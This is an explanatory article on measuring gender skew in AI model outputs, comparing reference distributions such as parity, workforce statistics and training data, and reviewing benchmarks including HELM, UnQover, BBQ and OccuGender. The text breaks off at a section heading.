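# Gender skew in AI models and real-world gender imbalance: what counts as bias, and against which base rate

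## How a gender skew is measured, and against what

Gender skew, in the study of AI models, is an unequal split between women and men in what a model produces about an occupation, an academic discipline or a social role. Researchers usually test for it with gender-unspecified prompts, which name the role without indicating the person's gender. A model asked to write a story about a nurse or draw an engineer will generally supply a gender anyway, so researchers can measure the proportion of women and men over many outputs. Evaluators often call an uneven proportion bias, but whether it is depends on which proportion counts as unbiased, and they disagree about that. Some compare the outputs with an equal split, some with the real workforce, and others with popular belief or the model's training text.

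Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked each of six leading language models 30 times to create a CEO in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the invented executives were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of the resident population, and an equal split would be 50%. Every model's share of women exceeded all three figures, but the size of the skew depends on which one is used as the baseline. The model with the fewest women was 44 percentage points above the share among chief executives but only 27 above the share in the population.

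A result of 77% from only 30 runs means 23 outputs were women, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 59% to 88%. Even the bottom of that range is above 50%, so chance is a poor explanation for the skew. More runs would narrow the range, but they would not show which of the three figures to compare it with.

### From probabilities to a share of women

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. A sampling program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore produce a woman on one run and a man on the next, so evaluators run it many times and count how often each appears.

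The count also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier words. Suppose that at the decisive word a model gives "she" a probability of 70% and "he" 30%. At a temperature of 1, about 70% of the outputs will use "she". Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which raises that share to 84%. At 0.2 it is almost 99%. The same model produces all three results. This arithmetic is a simplification, because in a real story the gender may emerge over several words, but low temperatures still turn a moderate lean into a near-uniform output.

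Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, dealt with this by testing OLMo 3, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, at four temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0. They sampled 20 stories at each temperature for each prompt that left the gender unspecified. A second language model then classified each character as a woman or a man, because some stories were in the first person and counting pronouns would have missed many cases. The researchers checked this classifier on 9,600 stories whose prompts had stated the gender. It matched the prompt in 90.5% of them, assigned the other gender in 5.5% and found no gender in the rest. Errors at that rate can hardly produce a skew of 40 points, though they could account for part of a skew of three or four.

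Gender skew is harder to measure in pictures than in text. Image generators turn a written description into a picture, which contains no pronouns, so a person or a program must assign an apparent gender from the face and clothing.

A chatbot's gender skew may come from either of two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model answers users, for instance by training it on example answers, on people's or models' preferences between answers, or on tasks whose results a program can check. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo 3 as it stood after each stage, so Gadhia and colleagues could compare the base model with three later versions.

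The usual real-world yardstick is a table from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which gives the share of women among employed people in each detailed occupation. The shares are annual averages from the Current Population Survey, a survey of households. A base rate is the share of women or men in a stated real population, so the base rate for an occupation in these statistics is its workforce share. The table covers people who hold a job, in two gender categories, under official occupational headings that do not always match everyday words. For "scientist", Gadhia and colleagues had to use the heading for life, physical and social science occupations as a whole. The latest annual figures, for 2025, average eleven months because the federal government shutdown prevented data collection for October, and the BLS warns that they are not strictly comparable with those of other years.

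### Bias as a distance from a reference

Bommasani and Liang (2024) argue in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* that bias is relative. For example, a translation system that exactly reproduces the patterns of its training data has no bias relative to that data, but it may have plenty relative to some standard for society at large if the data departed from that standard. They therefore define social bias as the divergence between the associations an evaluator observes between a concept, such as "scientist", and social groups, and a set of reference associations. The reference distribution is the split that the evaluator treats as unbiased, and a bias score can't be calculated without one.

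The calculation has three steps. The evaluator first measures how strongly the concept goes with each group. In generated text this can be a simple count, for example of the passages that mention a scientist together with female words and of those that mention one together with male words. The second step is to normalise, which by default means dividing each count by the total so that the results add up to one. The third is to take the distance between this observed distribution and the reference. Bommasani and Liang use the sum of the absolute differences, so that for two groups

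bias = |observed share of women − reference share of women| + |observed share of men − reference share of men|

Much of the older work measured bias as the strength of the male association minus the strength of the female one. Up to scale, the formula gives the same result when the reference is one half for each group, so the older measure assumes parity even though it has no explicit reference.

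Four references are common in work on occupations. The first is parity, meaning equal shares of women and men. The second is the workforce share, which is the base rate from labour statistics. The third is the split between women and men in the text or images from which the model learned. Bommasani and Liang name these three as examples of, respectively, an ideal, a social status quo and a technical contrast. The fourth is the perceived share, the split that survey respondents believe to hold for a role or associate with it. Gadhia and colleagues, for example, point to work on machine translation that compares the genders chosen for ambiguous job titles with both stereotypes and real occupational distributions.

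The direction of a measured skew can depend on the base rate. Suppose a model portrays 70% of the people in some job as women. The training data show 60% women in that job, survey respondents believe the figure is 75%, and labour statistics put it at 85%. The model overrepresents women relative to the training data but underrepresents them relative to the other two figures.

| Reference distribution | Women in the reference | Model's gap | Distance by the formula | Ratio of shares |
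|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | +20 points | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Training data | 60% | +10 points | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| Perceived share | 75% | −5 points | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Workforce share | 85% | −15 points | 0.30 | 0.82 |

An evaluator who compares the model's outputs with parity or with the training data will report too many women. One who compares the same outputs with public belief will report slightly too few, and one who uses labour statistics will report substantially too few. None of them has made an arithmetical mistake. The last column uses a different formula, the representation ratio from *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), which divides the observed share by the comparison share. This ratio falls from above one to below one at the same point in the table, so the choice of formula does not cause the reversal.

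The choice of reference can also determine whether a change to the model counts as increasing bias, reducing it or leaving it the same. Suppose an update raises the share of women from 70% to 80%. The distance from parity grows from 0.40 to 0.60, and the distance from the training data doubles. The distance from the workforce share falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The distance from the perceived share stays at 0.10, because the model has moved from five percentage points below it to five above.

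That unchanged score shows a weakness in the formula. A distance has no sign, so a reader who sees only 0.10 cannot tell a shortage of women from a surplus. Bommasani and Liang restore the sign in the tables of their 2022 preprint, which list "female-directed" scores with parity as the reference, on what appears to be a scale from −0.5 (all male) to +0.5 (all female). In Wikipedia passages that human readers judged, "nurse" scored +0.373 and "carpenter" −0.5. "Librarian" scored −0.105, on the male side, although Americans now think of it as a woman's job. Bommasani and Liang suggest that this is because most librarians in Wikipedia held prominent posts, such as Librarian of Congress, that men have historically filled. A model that matched Wikipedia's gender balance for librarians would therefore not match the workforce's.

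Gender skew can also be measured against population figures. This gives nearly the same result as measuring against parity, since women are close to half of the population in the United States and most other countries. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of faces from eight image generators, compares gender, race and age with the global population. One of the generators, Flux, was 14 percentage points from the global gender split, and would have been about as far from parity. For race or religion, however, population shares are far from equal.

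### When nobody names the reference

Early studies of large language models often measured gender skew against parity without stating that baseline. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI's developers tested GPT-3 in 2020 with openings such as "The [occupation] was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. The survey describes 83% of 388 occupations as "biased towards males". An occupation counts as biased towards males if the male words are more likely than the female ones, so the baseline is equal probability. If women were 20% of the workers in an occupation and the model gave them 30%, the occupation would still count as biased towards males, although the model's share of women would be higher than the labour market's.

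*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) takes a more careful approach. It presents HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compared 30 language models and included a measure of demographic representation. For gender, the measure uses a list of female words ("she", "daughter", "aunt" and so on) and a list of male words. It counts how often words from each list appear in a model's outputs, converts the counts to shares, and computes the total variation distance from a reference. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so for women and men it equals the absolute gap between the share of women and the reference share. HELM's reference is uniform, meaning equal shares, so the worst possible score for two genders is 0.5. A companion measure for stereotypical associations does the same but counts only the outputs that mention a given term, such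 as an occupation, and then averages over a list of terms.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the method with four short outputs, three about a mathematician and one about a family playing soccer. The four outputs contain five male words and two female ones, so the female share is 2/7, or 29%, and the demographic representation score is 0.214. The three outputs about the mathematician contain three male words and one female word, which gives a score of 0.25.

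The HELM score counts words, not people. Two of the three mathematicians are men and one is a woman, so counting people would put women at 33% instead of 25% and the score at 0.17. The results differ because the sentence about one of the men contains both "his" and "he", which are counted separately. HELM scores are therefore not interchangeable with the shares of generated characters in later studies, even where both use parity.

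HELM applied the measure to tasks that included summarising news articles and answering questions about the plots of books and films. A faithful summary of an article about a male politician will contain male words, so a model that summarises a collection of such articles well will move away from the uniform reference of parity. The score in these tasks therefore partly reflects the choice of material.

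The methods section of the HELM paper names the uniform distribution as its reference and says that others are possible, and an appendix explains that a model has no bias in this sense if it mentions the groups at equal rates. The results, however, don't restate the reference. The summary of findings describes biases in the models' outputs as low on average for the core tasks, and the analysis says that on some tasks the "less gender biased" models tend to be more toxic. Most readers go straight to the findings, so they will take bias for a property of the model, like its size. The models might have ranked differently if the same outputs had been compared with a workforce reference.

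In later work, the reference is still adjustable and parity is still the readiest choice. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package that implements both HELM measures, lets the user set the reference and gives the uniform distribution as its example. The survey *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) defines demographic representation as closeness to a predefined reference, "e.g., uniform distribution". Some researchers do give reasons for their choice of reference. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) prefers equal to proportional representation on the grounds that it counteracts stereotypes and historical imbalances and makes underrepresented groups visible. Readers may disagree with that reasoning, but they can see what the scores are based on.

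### Whether any reference is better justified than another

Bias can be defined relative to any reference distribution, even the model's own output, against which every model is unbiased. A sceptic might therefore conclude that bias is a matter of taste, and the definition alone does not rule this out. Bommasani and Liang regard the freedom to choose a reference as an advantage, because people with different moral views can use one framework and state where they differ. The framework makes the choice of reference visible, but it does not rank the possible references.

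Some questions, though, determine which reference to use, so the choice is not a matter of preference. Anyone who wants to know whether training enlarged an imbalance in the source text has to compare the outputs with that text rather than with the workforce. Bommasani and Liang made this comparison for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A larger imbalance in a model's outputs than in its training data is called bias amplification. Anyone who wants to know whether a model gives an accurate impression of who works as a plumber needs labour statistics. Both questions are factual, though they can be hard to answer.

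Zheng and colleagues propose three terms for the hard case, in which an evaluator wants to say that a model's outputs should look different. A reference, in their narrower sense, records what some population looks like. A comparator is any distribution that an evaluator puts into the distance formula. A target is a comparator that the evaluator has adopted as the standard for a particular use. The same BLS table can serve as more than one of these. Bommasani and Liang used US employment data to check their own instrument, testing whether gender associations in a century of English text rose and fell with employment. The two did move together, with a correlation of 0.83 in the preprint's tables. Gadhia and colleagues measure OLMo 3 against BLS shares but say they do not consider these shares a target that models should match.

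To turn a record into a target, in the account of Zheng and colleagues, an evaluator has to settle four things:

- what exactly is under assessment, for what use, and what counts as one output
- which people's representation matters for that use, and why
- how to divide the shares among those people
- which data source and which categories to use

Even then, interpreting the resulting number as a degree of unfairness takes further premises. The scheme does not favour a reference in advance, but it can be used to identify weak arguments for one. Accurate labour statistics describe the workforce well, but that alone does not make them a standard. Equal shares are not a neutral fallback either, because they depend on how many gender categories the evaluator recognises. Parity is a half each with women and men, but a third each if a third category is added, even though the population is the same.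 For invented characters, Zheng and colleagues defend a reference based on the population of the place named in the prompt. Whether their argument succeeds is part of the later question of whether outputs should match the real share.

They also measured how much the choice of base rate affects the scores. They collected 51,840 outputs from six models, covering six roles and twelve geographic settings, and scored them for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. They scored the same outputs twice with the same method, first against population shares and then against equal shares for every category. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for a given combination of role, place and attribute moved by between 0.28 and 0.36 on average, depending on the model. Between 13% and 40% of the combinations switched between acceptable and unacceptable, depending on the model and how strict a threshold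 the researchers set. The test did not cover gender, for which switching between these two base rates would matter little because the population is so close to parity. Switching from parity to the workforce share would probably matter more, since the two differ by 17 points for American CEOs.

Some findings about gender in AI models do not depend on this dispute, because the studies state the gender in the prompt and look at what else changes. In the other half of their experiment, Gadhia and colleagues asked for stories about women and men with the same job and education, then compared how varied and how favourable the stories were. This comparison also uses a reference, namely no difference between the two sets of stories, but few people would contest it, and labour statistics offer no alternative to it. The dispute is sharpest for prompts that leave gender unspecified, where no single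 output is an error and only the proportion can be criticised. For these prompts, Zheng and colleagues leave open whether a given use has exactly one justified target.

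## Prompts that leave gender out

When a prompt leaves gender out, any word in it can still affect whether the model supplies a woman or a man. An evaluator who wants to know which gender a model associates with "engineer" has to separate the effect of that word from the effects of the surrounding sentence, the order of the names, the grammar of the language and the model's general habits. Researchers have devised several kinds of test, each of which removes some of these influences but lets others in. The models in the early tests are now obsolete, but later evaluators have kept most of the methods.

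### Filling in a pronoun

The simplest test removes the pronoun from a sentence and has the model fill the gap. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), Kurita, Vyas and colleagues ran this test on BERT, a Google model trained to predict missing words from the words on either side. They gave it sentences such as "___ is a programmer" and measured the probabilities it assigned to "he" and "she".

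Those two probabilities can't simply be compared. If a model prefers "he" in almost every sentence, almost every job will look male. Kurita and colleagues therefore hid the job as well, and recorded how likely each pronoun was in "___ is a ___". They called this the prior. Dividing by it shows how much the job raises or lowers the probability of each pronoun, and the score is the difference between the two results on a logarithmic scale:

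score = log [P(he, with the job) / P(he, without it)] − log [P(she, with the job) / P(she, without it)]

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 40% and "she" 10% when the prompt names no job, and 40% and 20% when the job is "librarian". Adding the job leaves the probability of "he" unchanged and doubles that of "she", so the score is log 1 − log 2, or −0.69. The test counts this as a female association even though the model would still write "he" twice as often as "she".

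The corrected score is a reasonable measure of whether this job moves the model towards women. It doesn't predict what a reader will see, because readers see the uncorrected output. It also isn't comparable with a workforce share, because it isn't a proportion. And the correction deliberately removes a general preference for men that some users would regard as the main problem.

The correction may also be incomplete. Kurita and colleagues took job titles from the 1,000 best-paid positions in a Maryland county's salary records, and BERT associated 88.5% of them more strongly with men. But it did the same for 80.0% of a list of positive character traits and 78.9% of a list of negative ones, so the result for job titles is not clear evidence of a specific link between men and well-paid work. If nearly any word comes out male, some of the general preference for "he" probably remains after the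 correction, perhaps because a sentence with two gaps is a poor match for a sentence with one.

*Hurtful Words* (2020) applied the same score to language models for clinical text, where many conditions are more common in one sex. The paper cautions that a statistically significant score need not mean unintended bias, and it interprets scores in light of disease prevalence and the gender ratios in the hospital records.

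### Questions that the text cannot answer

*UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (Li, Khot and colleagues, 2020) tests models that answer questions about a short paragraph. Its method, UnQover, uses paragraphs that give no reason to favor any answer. In one example, Gerald lives in the same city as Jennifer, and the question is who was a hunter. A model with no association between gender and hunting should give the two names equal scores.

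In practice the scores also reflected two errors that had nothing to do with gender. The models were sensitive to which name came first, and they often failed to change their answer when the question was negated. One model produced these scores for the hunter example:

| Order of names | Question | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald first | Who was a hunter? | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Gerald first | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.35 | 0.62 |
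| Jennifer first | Who was a hunter? | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Jennifer first | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.12 | 0.86 |

An evaluator who ran only the first version would conclude that the model favours Jennifer as the hunter, but when the names swap places, it favours Gerald. Negating the question should reverse the scores, yet Jennifer still scores higher when Gerald is named first.

UnQover cancels both errors by combining all four versions. For each person, it averages the scores over the two orders and subtracts the corresponding average for the negated question:

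B(person) = average score for "was a hunter" − average score for "can never be a hunter"

C(Gerald, Jennifer) = ½ [B(Gerald) − B(Jennifer)]

For Gerald, B is 0.40 − 0.235, or about 0.16. For Jennifer, it is 0.59 − 0.74, or −0.15. C is half the difference between them, about 0.16, and its positive sign means that the model associates hunting with Gerald. (Li and colleagues give 0.31 for this example, which is the difference before halving.) Averaging over the two orders removes the effect of which name comes first. Subtracting the score for the negated question removes any preference for the name "Jennifer" that is independent of hunting, but only roughly, because "can never be" is stronger than a simple negation of "was".

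Li and colleagues then averaged over 70 male names, 70 female names, 70 occupations and four sentence patterns. All the models they had trained on one standard set of questions linked "nurse", "model" and "dancer" with female names. The smallest of these models leaned towards male names for every occupation, though only slightly for the jobs it ranked as most female, and its ranking of the jobs still resembled the others'.

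UnQover measures differences in scores, including differences too small to change an answer. *BBQ*, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), is designed to count only the cases in which a stereotype appears in the model's answer. It gives the model a third option, some version of "unknown". In one item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The correct answer is "unknown". Other versions of the item add a sentence that answers the question, to test whether the model follows the stereotype despite the evidence.

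Each item also comes with the opposite question, here who is good at maths. A model that answers "the girl" to both questions is favouring the word rather than applying a stereotype about girls and maths. *BharatBBQ* (2025), a version for the Indian context, calls this a general lexical bias and separates it from stereotypical bias.

For the ambiguous questions the score is

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown" − 1)

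Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 50 questions out of 100, and 35 of its other 50 answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. A second model answers "unknown" 98 times, and both of its remaining answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.02 × 1, or 0.02. The lower score is sensible if the concern is harm to users, because the second model hardly ever gives a stereotyped answer. But the score is nearly useless as a measure of what the model associates with girls, because training a model to abstain lowers the score whether or not the association has changed. Parrish and colleagues warn against taking a low score as evidence of an unbiased model.

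In the benchmark's original tests, models of that period often failed to abstain. Between 56% and 77% of their wrong answers to ambiguous questions matched the stereotype, depending on the model. The benchmark is still in use. *MASCRDM* (2026) reports a score scaled in the same way, but calculates it from the likelihoods of the three answers, so the model never has to write "unknown" unprompted.

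Parrish and colleagues accept that some of the stereotypes in BBQ correspond to real differences between groups, such as the higher rate of hearing trouble among older adults. But they argue that this gives no reason to attribute hearing loss to a particular person in the text. Because the model can always decline to choose, labour statistics cannot justify a stereotyped choice. The argument is harder to apply when the task requires the model to create a character.

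### Stories and translations

Open-ended stories are closer to how people use chatbots, and the OLMo 3 study relied on them. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be, say, an accountant. The model can pick a name, a pronoun and a family, and can also avoid gender altogether.

The wording of the prompt can still skew the result. Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, noticed in early trials that language models often put "he" into active sentences, such as one where someone "gave me suggestions". An evaluator who used that sentence for engineers and a different one for nurses would confuse the effect of the sentence with that of the job. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote 50 templates and put every job into each one, so that a template's quirks affect all jobs alike.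 Others go further and exclude sentences whose remaining words tend to appear with one gender in the training text.

In translation, the grammar of the target language may require a gender that the source text doesn't specify. Turkish, for example, has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English usually has to choose between them. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) reports an early test of this on Google Translate. The test compared, among other things, the numbers of male and gender-neutral pronouns in translations from twelve languages.

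English poses a similar problem as a source language. It has gendered pronouns, but most of its job titles are neutral, whereas Greek and French usually mark a job title or its article as masculine or feminine. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, studied translations from English into those two languages. They judge the proportion over many sentences, since both *l'acteur* and *l'actrice* are valid translations of "the actor". A language model finds the job titles in each translation and labels them masculine, feminine or unclear, and the researchers group them by an international classification of occupations. They then compute

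GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) / reference share

separately for masculine and feminine forms, with either parity or labour statistics as the reference.

GRAPE is a relative measure, which can mislead a casual reader. If 20% of the workers in a job are women and a system uses the feminine form 10% of the time, the feminine score measured against the workforce is −0.5 and the masculine score is +0.125, though both describe the same gap of ten percentage points. Measured against parity, the scores are −0.8 and +0.8.

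A masculine form in the translation doesn't necessarily refer to a man, because Spanish and French speakers commonly use the masculine for a person whose gender they don't know. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested how GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other systems translated 1,827 sentences into Spanish and French from Basque, which has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns. The paper compared the results with employment statistics for the Basque Country and found a systematic preference for masculine forms. It is hard to say how much of that preference reflects assumptions about workers and how much reflects grammatical convention. In a companion set of Spanish sentences that refer to people, about 60% used the masculine by this convention.

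The target language does not always force a choice between masculine and feminine. *FairTranslate* (2025) accepts *ingénieur*, *ingénieure* and the inclusive spelling *ingénieur.e* as translations of an engineer of unstated gender. When a sentence mentions several people, other cues can affect which gender the model chooses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) labels its test sentences for some of these cues, including which noun is the grammatical subject, which noun comes last before the pronoun, and whether a gendered name appears.

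### A gender given a job, or a job given a gender

Most of these tests specify a job and record the gender in the model's output, but a test can also specify the gender and record the job. The two methods measure different probabilities, and each corresponds to a different labour statistic.

In a hypothetical workforce of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 90 of the 100 nurses are women. Women are therefore 90% of nurses, but only 9% of women are nurses. If a model writes 100 stories about a nurse, the share of female characters should be compared with the 90%. If it completes "The woman works as a" 1,000 times, the share of nurses should be compared with the 9%.

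A model can match the real share of nurses who are women and still badly overstate the share of women who are nurses. Suppose it answers "nurse" in 270 of 1,000 completions about a woman and in 30 of 1,000 about a man. Women then make up 90% of its 300 nurses, exactly as in the workforce, but 27% of the women it describes are nurses, three times the real rate.

Combining the two sets of completions this way is valid only because the imaginary workforce is half female. If it were 40% female, the evaluator would have to weight the completions accordingly, and women would make up 86% of the model's nurses.

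Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, specified gender in the prompt. They had GPT-2 complete "The woman works as a" and "The man works as a" 7,000 times each, along with many variants that added an ethnicity, a religion or another attribute. Because they had prompted for every group equally often, they rescaled the results by the gender and ethnic composition of the US workforce before comparing them with BLS figures for 2019. They could match 44 of the model's 50 most frequent jobs to an official job category.

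Job by job, GPT-2 was less segregated than the labour market. In jobs where women held fewer than a quarter of the real positions, the model's share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points higher than the BLS share. Where they held more than three quarters, it was 6.5 points lower. But the model gave women a much narrower range of jobs than they hold in reality. The five most common, led by waitress and nurse, accounted for 41% of its women, compared with 17% for the top five occupations of real American women. Men's jobs were also too concentrated, but by less. An evaluator who looked only at the share of women in each job would have missed this clustering and concluded that GPT-2 moderates occupational segregation. Some of the clustering may come from the prompt, since short completions tend to be familiar one-word titles and "waitress" already means a woman.

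OccuGender, a benchmark built by Chen and colleagues, names a job and measures which gender a model associates with it. It covers 40 jobs, chosen from those with the highest shares of women or of men in BLS data for 2021. Half of its templates ask directly for the person's gender. The other half prompt the model to talk about the person, and the benchmark records the probability of the next pronoun. Chen and colleagues prefer to go from job to gender rather than the reverse because English has only a few ways of indicating a gender but countless ways of describing a job, so the probabilities are easier to add up. The current version tests ten open models from 2023 and 2024, all of which leaned towards men for the male-majority jobs and towards women for the female-majority ones.

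OccuGender includes no occupations near an even gender split, which limits what it can show. Women average 89.2% of workers in its female-majority jobs and 5.6% in its male-majority jobs. Chen and colleagues decline to define an unbiased model. They suggest that equal probabilities would suit one purpose and gender-neutral answers another.

### How outputs become women and men

Every count depends on a rule for inferring gender from the output. Names are convenient, but Parrish and colleagues call them "a highly imperfect proxy". They used the 20 most common names for each sex in the 1990 US census. These are the clearest cases, but they belong mostly to one country and a few generations. The result can also depend on the cue. In almost identical sentences, two of the larger models they tested relied on gender stereotypes more when choosing between male and female names than between "man"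 and "woman".

Pronouns are more explicit, but a long text contains many. Lum and colleagues label a text male if more than half of its gendered pronouns are male and female otherwise, so a tie counts as female. A story about a boy could also count as female if he spends most of it with his grandmother. For pictures, a program with only two labels gives one of them to every face, so the count has no equivalent of "they".

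How evaluators treat neutral outputs can matter more than any of this. OccuGender keeps them as a third category, which includes "they" and answers that mention a non-binary gender, so readers can work out what the results would have been under other rules. On the indirect prompts, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model from 2024, gave average probabilities of 75.0% female, 9.2% male and 15.8% neutral or other for female-majority jobs, and 10.7% female, 73.0% male and 16.2% neutral or other for male-majority jobs.

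| Treatment of neutral outputs | Women, female-majority jobs | Women, male-majority jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as a third category | 75.0% | 10.7% |
| Count half towards each gender | 82.9% | 18.8% |
| Drop | 89.1% | 12.8% |
| *BLS share, for comparison* | *89.2%* | *5.6%* |

In female-majority jobs, the model appears to match the workforce almost perfectly if we drop the neutral outputs, but its share of women is 14 points too low if we keep them. In male-majority jobs, its share of women exceeds the BLS share by 5 to 13 points. These figures come from averages over 20 jobs, so calculating them job by job would give slightly different results.

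Studies still often drop gender-neutral outputs. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues leave out translations that preserve the ambiguity, partly because neither parity nor labour statistics have a neutral category to compare them with. These made up less than 15% of translations on average. Lum and colleagues drop texts without gendered pronouns. The resulting shares apply only to outputs in which the model specified a gender. They would be misleading if, for instance, a model tended to write "they" for the very jobs where its gender skew would otherwise have been strongest. BBQ instead counts each neutral answer as a success.

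### Whether short tests predict longer tasks

Short tests are easy to run, and developers have relied on them. Lum and colleagues noted that Anthropic and Google had both presented lower BBQ scores as improvements on earlier models. They asked whether a short test of this general kind predicts how a model behaves in ordinary work.

In their short test, the researchers gave the model the fragment "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the three longer tasks, they asked for bedtime stories, brief profiles of imaginary product users, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. All four tasks used the same 40 occupations. For each task, they calculated how far the model was from parity, whether it leaned towards men or women overall, and how strongly its choices followed the majority gender of each job. They ran the longer tasks on nine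 models but the short test on only seven, because they could not obtain word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral.

Models' scores on the short test were a poor guide to their scores on the long tasks. The nine rank correlations, one for each combination of measure and task, averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. A developer choosing among three sizes of Llama 2 by distance from parity would have picked the middle one. That size was the least biased in three of nine comparisons on the long tasks, no better than a random choice would be expected to do. The long tasks did not predict each other much better, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

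The study covered only seven models from two families. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual significance test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Two further checks make the negative result more convincing. Lum and colleagues looked at individual occupations in the Llama 2 models, which gave them many more data points, and again found no correlation between the short test and the long tasks. They also reworded the prompts, and the results varied significantly more across wordings of the short test than across wordings of any one long task. They conclude only that there is not yet evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as stand-ins for realistic use. Nobody has validated their own tasks against what users actually request, or measured the tasks' effect on readers.

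The result is relevant to the term "latent bias", which evaluators use for a gender association that a model holds but may show only under some prompts or measurements. The term suggests a single quantity inside the model that some tests reveal more clearly than others. This fits some of the discrepancies between tests. A model may score "he" slightly above "she" without the difference ever changing its answer, in which case UnQover will detect the difference and BBQ will not. A model may also have learned to answer "unknown" while keeping an association that returns when it has to invent a character.

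In Lum and colleagues' tests, a model's rank on bedtime stories barely predicted its rank on user profiles, even though both tasks require a character and neither offers an "unknown" option. Models may have learned separate habits for separate genres, with one balance of girls and boys for children's stories and another for product research. The mismatch could also be sampling noise, which the data cannot rule out because the set of models was small. Some evidence suggests a bias shared across prompts, since nurses came out female in both UnQover's pronoun-free questions and Kirk and colleagues' completions. But nursing is an extreme case, and agreement on extreme cases is little evidence of agreement on the jobs in between or on the size of the skew. Until someone shows that the measurements are correlated, a finding of latent bias applies only to the kind of prompt that produced it, and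 a model with a good BBQ score could still write stories in which nearly every nurse is a woman.

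## Overall shift, exaggeration and rank order

Suppose an evaluator uses one kind of prompt to test a model on 100 occupations, and for each one measures the gap between the share of women in the model's outputs and their share of the workforce. These gaps are usually summarised by their average. The average can be zero even when the model produces almost no women in male-majority jobs and almost no men in female-majority ones, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

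### Splitting the gap in two

A simple formula separates two ways in which a model can depart from the workforce:

log-odds(output) = a + b × log-odds(workforce)

The odds are the number of women for each man, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A job that is 50% female has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A job that is 10% female has odds of 1/9 and log-odds of −2.2, and a job that is 90% female has odds of 9 and log-odds of +2.2. Working with odds keeps every predicted share between 0% and 100%, whereas adding percentage points can push a share outside that range.

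The number a is the overall shift towards women (if a is positive) or men (if it is negative) across all jobs. It multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor in every job, about 2.7 when a = 1. The number b measures exaggeration, and is the power to which the workforce odds are raised. When a = 0, setting b = 2 turns a workforce ratio of one woman to nine men into one woman to 81 men. More generally, with no overall shift, a b above 1 makes male-majority jobs more male and female-majority jobs more female, while a b between 0 and 1 moves both closer to an even split. A model that reproduced the workforce exactly would have a = 0 and b = 1.

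| Women in the workforce | a = 0, b = 2 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 23% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% | over 99% |
| *Average gap* | *0 points* | *+14 points* | *+9 points* |

With exaggeration alone, a nine-point shortage of women in the male-majority job cancels a nine-point surplus in the female-majority job, so the average gap is zero. With a shift alone, the average gap is 14 points, but the balanced job moves by 23 points and the female-majority job by only six, because there is little room above 90%. A reader might conclude from these gaps that the model favours women most in balanced jobs, even though it applied the same factor to all three.

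The last column combines the shift and the exaggeration. On average, women's share is nine percentage points above their share of the workforce, yet the male-majority job has only a third as many women as in reality. The two effects cancel out in a job that is 27% female. The model produces too few women in jobs below that level and too many in jobs above it.

The average gap also depends on which jobs are tested, so two honest evaluators could disagree about which gender the same model favours. If the model with exaggeration alone is tested on three jobs that are 10% female and one that is 90% female, its average gap is −4 points. With three jobs that are 90% female and one that is 10% female, the average gap is +4 points.

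The formula describes a tendency across many jobs, but individual jobs can depart from it. A job's residual is the difference between the log-odds in the model's output and the log-odds the formula predicts. About 23% of American chefs are women, so with a = 1 and b = 2 the formula predicts that 20% of a model's chefs will be women. If 59% are, the residual is +1.8, so the odds are about six times those predicted. The model must have some association with the word "chef" that the formula does not capture.

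Rank order is the order of the jobs from most male to most female. Researchers usually compare two rank orders with Kendall's tau, which is the share of job pairs that the two lists put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical orders score 1, and unrelated orders score about 0. All three columns of the table keep the workforce's order, as would any other value of a and any positive value of b. A model could therefore score 1 against labour statistics even if its share for every job were wrong.

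### Why a best guess exaggerates

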